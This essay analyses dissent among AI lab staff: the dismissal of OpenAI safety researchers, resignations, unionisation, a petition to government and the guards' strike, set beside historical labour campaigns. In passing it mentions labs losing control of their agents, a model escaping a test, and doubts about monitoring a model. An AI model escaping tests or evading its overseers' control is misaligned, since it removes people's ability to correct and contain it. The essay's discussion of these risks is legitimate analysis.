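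OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

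The researchers replied on 8 October in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking the concerns, published in The Information, about how well the company could monitor its Astra model. They also denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Korbak said the company had told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove the access when she no longer needed it. The letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that all three lost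 their jobs for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell who is right. The different reasons that Korbak and Wang report could mean that the company found separate breaches, or that it wanted these people gone and looked for grounds. Wang confirms that access to confidential material was an issue, but gives an innocent explanation. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but its silence makes its charge impossible to check. Written reasons and access records would help settle the matter.

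SB 53 would help the three only if protected reports contributed to their dismissal. Warnings to their managers about a catastrophic risk could qualify. However, the law does not list METR as a permitted recipient, even though OpenAI had brought METR in.

The dismissals may make other staff less willing to speak up, even if OpenAI had sound reasons, because colleagues have to guess what is safe to say. They also show a weakness in relying on a few people with the right values, which is that the company can remove them. Korbak was helping outsiders examine a serious failure, about as useful a role as a safety-minded insider could hope for. He says a security guard took his badge and walked him out after one meeting.

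### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

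Bengio's call to leave came a month later. He first argues that neither the companies nor any country can yet build such AI safely, citing the recent incidents in which companies lost control of their agents. Hubinger's reply to Coxon suggests that many people who stay would accept that claim.

They are more likely to dispute Bengio's next claim, that safety staff are not slowing the race enough. He writes that safety work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. The record so far mostly supports him. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes how Alex Turner spent months arguing for stronger restrictions on military use, but he did not stop Google's Pentagon contract. Insiders' successes are harder to see, though, since a manager who quietly delays a model after a colleague's warning has no reason to announce it. Bengio also concedes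 that staff have far more information and resources than the public.

The usual defence of staying is that the work will continue regardless. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, reports that many safety researchers feel trapped between leaving the work to less conscientious people and taking part in what may be enormous harm. Companies justify continuing by arguing that China must not get there first and that each trusts only itself to use the technology morally. Bengio replies that winning a race does not help if the winner cannot control what it has built. This is a good reply to the companies, but an employee can accept it and still believe that her resignation would not slow her company down.

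How much a replacement matters depends on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so if Anthropic took three months to replace him, the delay was what he wanted. A gap in the safety team would be a loss by his own standards. Benton did leave a safety team, but he joined METR and continued to work on the problem from outside. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He is recruiting for LawZero, which gives him an interest in the argument, but the jobs there also address the worry that people who leave would be wasting their skills.

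Those who stay also have to assume that doing good work inside the company does not help it do harm. Liguori came to doubt this. She worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient, in a DeepMind team that looked for beneficial uses of the technology. She later described her job to Breese as "building the nice face of the devil". She thought it hypocritical to discuss such projects without mentioning Google's cloud contract with Israel. Safety research can also help a company do harm if it reassures customers and officials while the company is still taking risks the researchers consider too high.

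A comment in *Unions for AI safety?*, an earlier Effective Altruism Forum discussion, points out that when worried people move to a more careful company, fewer are left to organise elsewhere. OpenAI lost people this way when Anthropic's founders left, which also added a competitor to the race. It lost another in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and moved to Anthropic.

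In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers, 300 would stop work over a serious safety failure, and management would give way if 250 did. Over a year, 150 of the 300 resign one by one. If one in ten of their replacements shares their concern, only 165 people would still act, too few to force a change. To keep the number at 300, those who left would have had to win over 135 of their former colleagues. Resignations do persuade some people, or at least get them talking. Benton wrote his account when he did because of Coxon's resignation, and Hubinger put his own estimate of the danger on record. But persuading nearly one colleague per resignation is a lot to expect.

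If the same 300 had threatened to leave together unless management met a stated demand, they would have had the leverage of all 300 at once. Bengio's readers and their critics mostly debate what one researcher should do. Researchers' ability to check AI development depends more on whether they act at the same time and attach a condition to their leaving, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

### Organising as labour

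In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and worked with Kokotajlo on the forecast *AI 2027*, argued for labour organisation at AI companies. Organising for safety would combine the two ways of choosing an agent, because people would join out of fear and use the power their position gives them.

Labour organisation could also ease a coordination problem that Benton raises. He would count merely keeping AI progress at today's pace as a win, but notes that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would risk breaking antitrust law. American law largely exempts unions from antitrust rules when they pursue their members' own interests without colluding with employers. Staff at several labs might therefore face less legal risk in agreeing to refuse certain work than their employers would in agreeing to slow down, though a court might not treat the speed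 of research as a matter of working conditions.

One participant in *Unions for AI safety?* knew of no union that had chosen to speed up AI development. That is less reassuring now, because many American unions see reasons to back the AI industry despite predictions of huge job losses, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The building trades, for example, stand to gain jobs. A union of AI researchers would have its members' shares to protect, and might well use its power to win larger equity grants and faster access to chips.

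The forum discussion contains two more objections. Workers often act over dangers to themselves but much less often over harm to others, such as a factory's air pollution. AI that could kill everyone would endanger its builders too, but the danger may seem remote to someone facing an immediate deadline. Companies might also start screening out applicants who seem likely to slow them down. In the invented lab, perfect screening would reduce the number willing to act from 165 to 150, so the departures would do far more damage than the screening. Over many years of rapid hiring, though, screening could matter more.

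Who can join affects both problems. The name of the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff implies that members must share a belief, which would keep out colleagues who want to go faster but also limit the coalition to people who are already worried. A recognised union has to represent everyone in its bargaining unit, including people who think the danger is nonsense. It could therefore call far more people out on strike, though only for aims that most of them support. A coalition could also argue for safety inside a union that protects its members' right to do so.

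Some second-hand evidence suggests that staff at the American labs are interested in organising. A DeepMind employee in London told Steinhorn that people in the United States seemed to worry more about existential risk than about military contracts, and thought this might be enough to start a union movement there. The employee also said that some of Anthropic's staff were starting to support organising, partly because they object to changes in corporate governance that would centralise power. However, the employee thought Anthropic's staff were more devoted to their chief executive than people at other labs.

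### A petition to government

Most organised safety dissent has so far addressed the state instead of the employer. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a request for tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) presents it as a call to slow down so that safety and security measures can catch up. These are different demands, because someone who thinks the present pace is fine could still support the first, and a government could meet it without ever slowing AI down.

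The letter had nearly ninety times as many signatories as the Right to Warn letter two years earlier. Even if all of them had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have been only about one in nine of the two companies' combined staff, based on employee numbers reported in March and September, and Google and Meta are many times larger. The supporters included vice presidents at Meta and Google, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). Their names carry weight with officials, but they manage other employees on the owners' behalf, so the letter was not simply a protest by workers against management.

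The signatories asked for a check on AI development, but their petition is not itself a check because it set no consequences for ignoring it. They could go back to work on the systems they had asked the government to restrain. If Congress created a power to slow AI, the government would hold that power, and staff could not make a later administration use it.

Asking for a law may still have been more sensible than striking at one lab, because a law can bind all the labs in a country at once. Officials also need to know how fast models are improving and what has gone wrong in tests, and the staff know this first. But Bengio doubts that enough regulation will arrive in time, even though the companies themselves ask for it. He adds that Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own. If the companies already say they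 want regulation, a petition for it does not show what happens when staff and owners disagree. Staff would find out if they refused to work until their employer stopped lobbying against a particular bill.

### Speaking for people who did not choose them

Nobody elected the 1,134 signatories, and most people whose lives they want to protect have never heard of them. Whether this matters depends on what they claim. A researcher who reports that a model escaped from a test doesn't need a mandate, only evidence that other experts can check. She has much less authority when she says that a 10 per cent risk of extinction is too much to accept in exchange for faster medical research. Her training helps her estimate the risk, but it gives her no special right to decide how much of it other people should bear. Most people would probably agree with her, but someone with a fatal illness might accept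 more risk.

Safety dissenters also disagree about which dangers come first. Biddle contrasts Liguori's resignation over current military contracts with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Coxon resigned over what AI may do to everyone. A family in Gaza and a family in California might both want to slow AI down but disagree about what the industry should stop doing first. Staff who say they act for humanity are choosing among such priorities, even if they are sincere.

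Coxon's objection that private companies should not make this decision alone also applies to their employees, much like the democratic objection to a staff veto over military work. This is a reason to prefer a temporary refusal with a stated purpose, such as refusing until an independent evaluator has examined a model or a legislature has voted. That would leave the decision open for people with a better claim to make it. A permanent veto would need the consent of a much wider public, and safety dissenters so far have no organisation through which that public could give or withhold it.

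## Whether separate protests can become a common movement

Researchers at the frontier labs would be too few to transform society by themselves, even if they all agreed about the dangers of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together employ fewer than one in 10,000 working Americans. The researchers could meet the fourth condition for a historical agent, numbers, only as part of a much larger body of workers. Some socialists expect engineers to join a movement that lower-paid workers lead. Others think AI will unite the two groups by threatening everyone's job.

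### Engineers who learned from cleaners and cooks

*The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, a 2020 essay by Ben Tarnoff, traces engineers' protests back to the people who cleaned their offices. Apple's janitors worked for a contractor, but their union, the Service Employees International Union, aimed its campaign at Apple. Members protested at shareholder meetings, boycotted Apple's products and held a hunger strike outside its offices. In 1992, after a year and a half, more than 130 janitors won a contract. Between 2014 and 2017, another 5,000 subcontracted service workers in Silicon Valley joined unions. They earned about $20,000 a year on average, less than the median annual rent in the county.

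When Facebook's cafeteria staff were forming a union in 2017, engineers handed out leaflets, signed union organisers into the campus as their guests and joined them on visits to workers' homes. Some took part through the Tech Workers Coalition, which a union organiser and a software engineer founded in 2014. One Facebook employee told Tarnoff that he had absorbed investors' hostility to unions, but that the campaign made him realise a union was just a group of workers making demands together. He also learned to look for leverage and to measure how much of a workplace the organisers had reached.

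In Tarnoff's account, the 2016 election gave engineers a reason to use these lessons themselves. Executives who had denounced Donald Trump met him soon after he won, and their staff realised that nobody had consulted them. Tarnoff borrows Wright's idea of a contradictory location, in which an engineer's job gives her some evidence that she is a professional or future entrepreneur and some that she is a worker. Political conflict affects which view she takes, but the view also has to fit the facts of her job. Engineers had more reason to see themselves as workers after they tried to stop Project Maven and found that managers could ignore their objections.

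The evidence that contact with service workers changed engineers' minds comes mostly from people who became organisers. Stephanie Parker, who helped organise the 2018 Google walkout, said that cafeteria workers and security guards had inspired her. But thousands of her colleagues passed the same guards and did not organise, and people who volunteer to help a cafeteria union probably like unions already. Conflict with managers, rather than contact, could also explain the change. Tan, Luka and Mazo's finding that protests over contracts tend to precede protests over pay fits that explanation well. Comparing engineers at companies with and without service unions would help separate the effects of contact and conflict.

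Tarnoff, who has been involved with the coalition since 2016, does not expect engineers to lead. "The militancy of a software engineer is a fragile thing", he writes, because her job also gives her reasons to side with the owners. He concludes that the movement can transform society only if it takes its direction from people such as guards, Uber drivers and warehouse workers. In his own examples, engineers helped service workers win contracts, and some Amazon engineers travelled to Minnesota in 2019 to support a warehouse strike, but no guards or cooks directed a campaign over what a company builds. Guards may dislike a drone contract as much as engineers do, but those who cannot pay their rent have more urgent demands.

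### AI as a common opponent

*As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026), an interview with JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, presents tech workers' disputes as part of a wider battle against billionaire owners. It argues that disputes that began over single contracts became a class conflict because workers turned to unions and the owners responded with austerity and authoritarian politics. The interview calls for organising beyond labour law and workplace issues.

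This argument assumes that AI threatens tech workers' jobs. The early figures were modest. Jacobin's *The AI Gold Rush Is Cover for a Class War* (2025) reported that white-collar employment had fallen 1.9 per cent since 2022, with the losses concentrated in technology. Layoffs have continued, though most engineers still have jobs. But people can act on a fear of losing their jobs long before most of them are laid off.

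It is less certain that frightened workers will turn against their employer instead of competing with each other. Some do, such as the members of the New York Times Guild who rallied in May 2026 for protection from AI, higher pay and affordable health care. But KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's white-collar staff as still largely detached from organised labour, although AI and immigration enforcement have given them new reasons to join. Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager and Tech Workers Coalition organiser, told KQED that he became active in 2023 because of how Israel was using Google's technology in Gaza, not because of concern about his own job.

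The argument also assumes that tech workers face the same opponent, but AI does not threaten everyone at a company equally. A model that replaces a support engineer may make the researcher who trained it richer. Organising beyond the workplace could bring in allies from a public that increasingly dislikes AI, but an engineer at a street protest has no more power than anyone else there. She would need to strike over issues beyond her workplace to have more power, and British and American law gives such strikes little protection.

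### The security guards' strike

In November 2016, the Tech Workers Coalition began helping the service employees' union to organise Silicon Valley's security guards. Less than two years later, more than 3,000 guards, including some at Google and Facebook, had their first contract, according to Stand for Security's *Silicon Valley Security Officers Ratify First Contract* (2018). By 2026 the union's western branch represented 14,000 guards in California, more people than work at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Many of them protect hospitals, film studios and railway stations, so The News International's headline, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026), exaggerates their connection to AI.

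The guards work for contractors such as Allied Universal and Securitas, which began negotiating a new contract with the union in April. The contractors first offered to raise hourly pay by 25 cents over four years, according to Stand for Security's *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* (2026). The median wage is $20.09 an hour, according to 48 Hills' *Security guards protect billion-dollar tech companies—and can’t get a decent contract* (2026), so a guard earning that would get a rise of little more than 1 per cent. The guards wanted $30 an hour, health care for their families and a secure retirement. They authorised a strike on 2 September, and thousands walked out on 18 September, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026). By then they were asking for pay to rise gradually to $30. No settlement had been made public by early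 December, so it is too soon to say what the strike won.

The dispute had already affected Anthropic in August. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home*, reports that the company told its San Francisco staff to stay at home for two days after Allied Universal warned it of a possible strike, although the union said it knew of none. AI companies have good reason not to open their offices without guards. The News International reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have received threats against their staff, and that somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in April.

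Guards can close an office, but they cannot stop the work, because engineers can do most of it at home. Working from home also spares engineers from deciding whether to cross a picket line, and it ends the daily contact that was so important in Tarnoff's account. The supporters the union quoted after its September rally were politicians, not engineers.

The guards are asking for little relative to what AI companies earn. Suppose a lab has 200 guards who earn the median wage and each work 2,000 hours a year. Raising their pay to $30 an hour would cost about $4 million a year. Anthropic's annual revenue per employee is $6.6 million, according to EconoTimes. The guards therefore have a good chance of winning the raise if they can put pressure on the labs as well as the contractors, as Apple's janitors did in 1992. But such a small expense would not change the labs' plans for AI.

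American law also makes it hard for guards and engineers to help each other. Since 1947, federal law has barred unions from striking to pressure a company that does not employ their members. Allied Universal's guards could not strike to make OpenAI drop a military customer, for example. The same law prevents the National Labor Relations Board from certifying a union to represent guards if the union also admits other workers, because Congress feared that guards would side with colleagues on strike. In Britain, unions lost their legal protection for sympathy strikes in 1990, so DeepMind's staff could not lawfully strike in support of moderators in Nairobi.

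### A university union and Google's contractors

Tech workers have had more success joining a union that already included other occupations. In May 2026, 2,100 information technology staff at the University of California voted to join University Professional and Technical Employees, which also represents laboratory and health care staff. Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026) calls this the largest effort to organise technology workers in American history.

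The campaign benefited because some of the university's technology workers were already in the union while others with similar jobs were not, so staff could compare the two. Max Belasco, who manages teaching technology at a law school in Los Angeles, had accepted a promotion that meant leaving the union's bargaining unit. Within a year, colleagues who had stayed in the unit caught up on pay, and Belasco was paying more for health insurance and had less protection. Members also cited the protection against layoffs in the union's latest contract. Such comparisons may persuade people more reliably than the contact Tarnoff describes, because an engineer can learn more about what a union would do for her from the pay of a colleague in a similar job than from the pay of a cook.

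The result is hard to extend to the frontier labs. The university has no shareholders, and its staff do not own equity that could make them rich. Most of them maintain computer systems rather than build AI. They voted mainly for security and better conditions, although the union's leaders also want technology to serve the public.

Engineers and AI contractors have campaigned together at Google. In spring 2019, Google cut short the contracts of 34 temporary workers who had helped to write the "personality" of its voice assistant. More than 900 people at the company signed a letter of protest, Tarnoff reports, and Google promised better minimum standards for its contractors in the United States. The employees who signed had little to gain for themselves and used their leverage to help people who had much less, which is the kind of alliance the fourth condition requires. But the promise did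 not cover workers abroad, and part-time raters in the United States were still campaigning for the full standard in 2023.

Later in 2019, data analysts at HCL, a Google contractor in Pittsburgh, voted to join the United Steelworkers. The labour board's lawyers then accused HCL of moving some of the analysts' work to Poland. The Alphabet Workers Union has since organised employees and contractors together, but no known campaign has united a frontier lab's engineers with the people who label its data in Kenya. Such a campaign could be powerful. If engineers insisted that the lab keep its contract in Nairobi while labellers there bargained over pay, they would take away the lab's easiest response, which is to move the work. The engineers would gain nothing financially, though, and would have to keep up the pressure for as long as the lab could find cheaper labellers elsewhere.

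### Where workers' interests conflict

The labs' high valuations depend largely on the expectation that customers will pay for AI models to do work that people do now. A researcher with shares therefore gains financially if her models replace office workers. A translator who has lost her job to one of these models could fairly ask why she should support a strike by its builders. The researcher might answer that a union could make her employer share the gains or slow the change. In Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview, a guest says that unions gave factory workers a way to negotiate over automation and that most people facing AI lack one. Researchers could help them gain one, but they would have to accept less money from the technology they build.

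A campaign to slow AI down would also need to offer electricians other work, such as building housing or power lines, or the construction unions would probably oppose it.

Staff of competing companies have acted together when the same demand suited all of them. In September 2019, Amazon employees walked out to demand that the company eliminate its carbon emissions by 2030 and refuse special cloud contracts for oil companies, and workers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter joined them. A one-day protest at one company would have given its rivals little advantage, but a long research strike could give them more. If a strike delayed Anthropic's next model by three months, OpenAI's employees would own shares in a company that had just moved ahead. As shareholders, they would do best to keep working, whatever they thought of the strikers' cause.

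Competition between countries causes the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2019, Chinese programmers used GitHub to protest against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Microsoft and GitHub employees wrote an open letter asking their company to keep the protest online. Supporting shorter hours in China required no sacrifice from the Americans. A pause in AI research would seem riskier to many of them if Chinese labs carried on, and Chinese engineers could reason the same way about American labs. Chinese workers also have no right to form unions outside the state-backed federation, so an American union would have no independent Chinese union with which to negotiate a joint pause.

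Protesters who worry most about different dangers want different remedies. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may want the government to inspect the labs and approve new models. Someone who left Google over the Pentagon contract may distrust the government more than she distrusts Google. A software tester who fears unemployment might be content with a law against replacing staff, but that law would not address weapons or stop a lab from training a dangerous model. The wider public is also divided. Qureshi describes a coalition against AI that includes unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists fighting data centres and people who want to protect the powers of American states.

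| Demand | Workers who would gain | Workers who might lose |
|---|---|---|
| End a military contract | Engineers who object to weapons work | Staff whose jobs the contract pays for |
| Slow the training of new models | Staff who fear a catastrophe; office workers whom AI may replace | Data centre builders; employees with shares in a lab |
| Limit the replacement of staff by AI | Support staff, moderators and many workers outside the industry | Researchers whose employer sells the replacement |
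| Pay contractors on the same scale as employees | Data workers and guards | Contractors whose work the client then moves abroad |
| Protect staff who object or speak out | Dissenters in every group | Few, though managers would lose some control |

Protection for dissent is the most promising basis for an alliance, since people can want it without agreeing on what is wrong. An engineer who objects to a drone contract, a researcher who fears that AI will cause human extinction and a content moderator with post-traumatic stress all need to be able to speak without losing their jobs. But they could still disagree about which project to stop, and the alliance might split as soon as they had to choose.

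AI workers do not yet have the numbers a common movement needs. They have won gains for each other at Google and joined a broader union at the University of California, but nothing permanent connects researchers, data workers and guards across companies. Each group can usually reach a settlement that does not help the others.

### Polaroid and Lucas Aerospace

Two earlier campaigns suggest how workers might overcome these divisions. In October 1970, Caroline Hunter, a chemist at the camera company Polaroid, and Ken Williams, a photographer there, discovered that South Africa was using Polaroid equipment to make the passbooks it forced Black people to carry. They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, told the company to leave South Africa and called for a boycott. Theirs was one of the first American campaigns to make companies leave the country. Polaroid said it would stop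 selling to the South African government, and promised better pay for its distributor's Black employees and money for education. It dismissed Hunter in February 1971. Few of her colleagues had joined the movement, which relied instead on consumers, students and other opponents of apartheid. Polaroid ended its business in South Africa in November 1977, seven years after the campaign began, when a leak revealed that the distributor had secretly kept supplying the government. The pass laws lasted until 1986.

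At Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer that depended on military orders for about half its business, the workers were much better organised. Their elected representatives had formed a committee that spanned 17 sites and 13 unions and brought designers together with machine operators. Faced with job cuts, they asked the workforce what else its skills and machines could produce. Their plan of January 1976 contained about 150 ideas, including heat pumps, kidney machines, wind turbines and a vehicle that could run on roads and rails. Workers and sympathetic academics built several prototypes, and the campaign helped to delay some redundancies. But management refused to negotiate over the plan and never adopted it, the national unions were wary of a committee outside their own structures, and the Labour government did not intervene. In 1981, Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, a designer who had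 helped to lead the campaign.

Hunter and Williams had very little support inside Polaroid, so their success depended on a public that could refuse to buy its cameras. AI workers opposing a military contract would find that harder to copy because the customer is a government, though consumers did put pressure on OpenAI over its Pentagon agreement in 2026. The Lucas committee had numbers, organisation and an answer to members who feared losing their jobs if they gave up weapons, but it lacked control over investment.

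A similar plan for AI could begin with useful work that staff already know how to do, such as making electricity grids more efficient, which was Sofia Liguori's job at DeepMind. It would be easier to carry out than the Lucas plan in one respect, because a company can switch chips between tasks without building a new factory. Data workers could propose safer ways to moderate content, and electricians could say what else needs building. But owners who expect far higher profits from replacing office workers would have little reason to agree, and the workers proposing the plan would need enough power to refuse the work those owners prefer.
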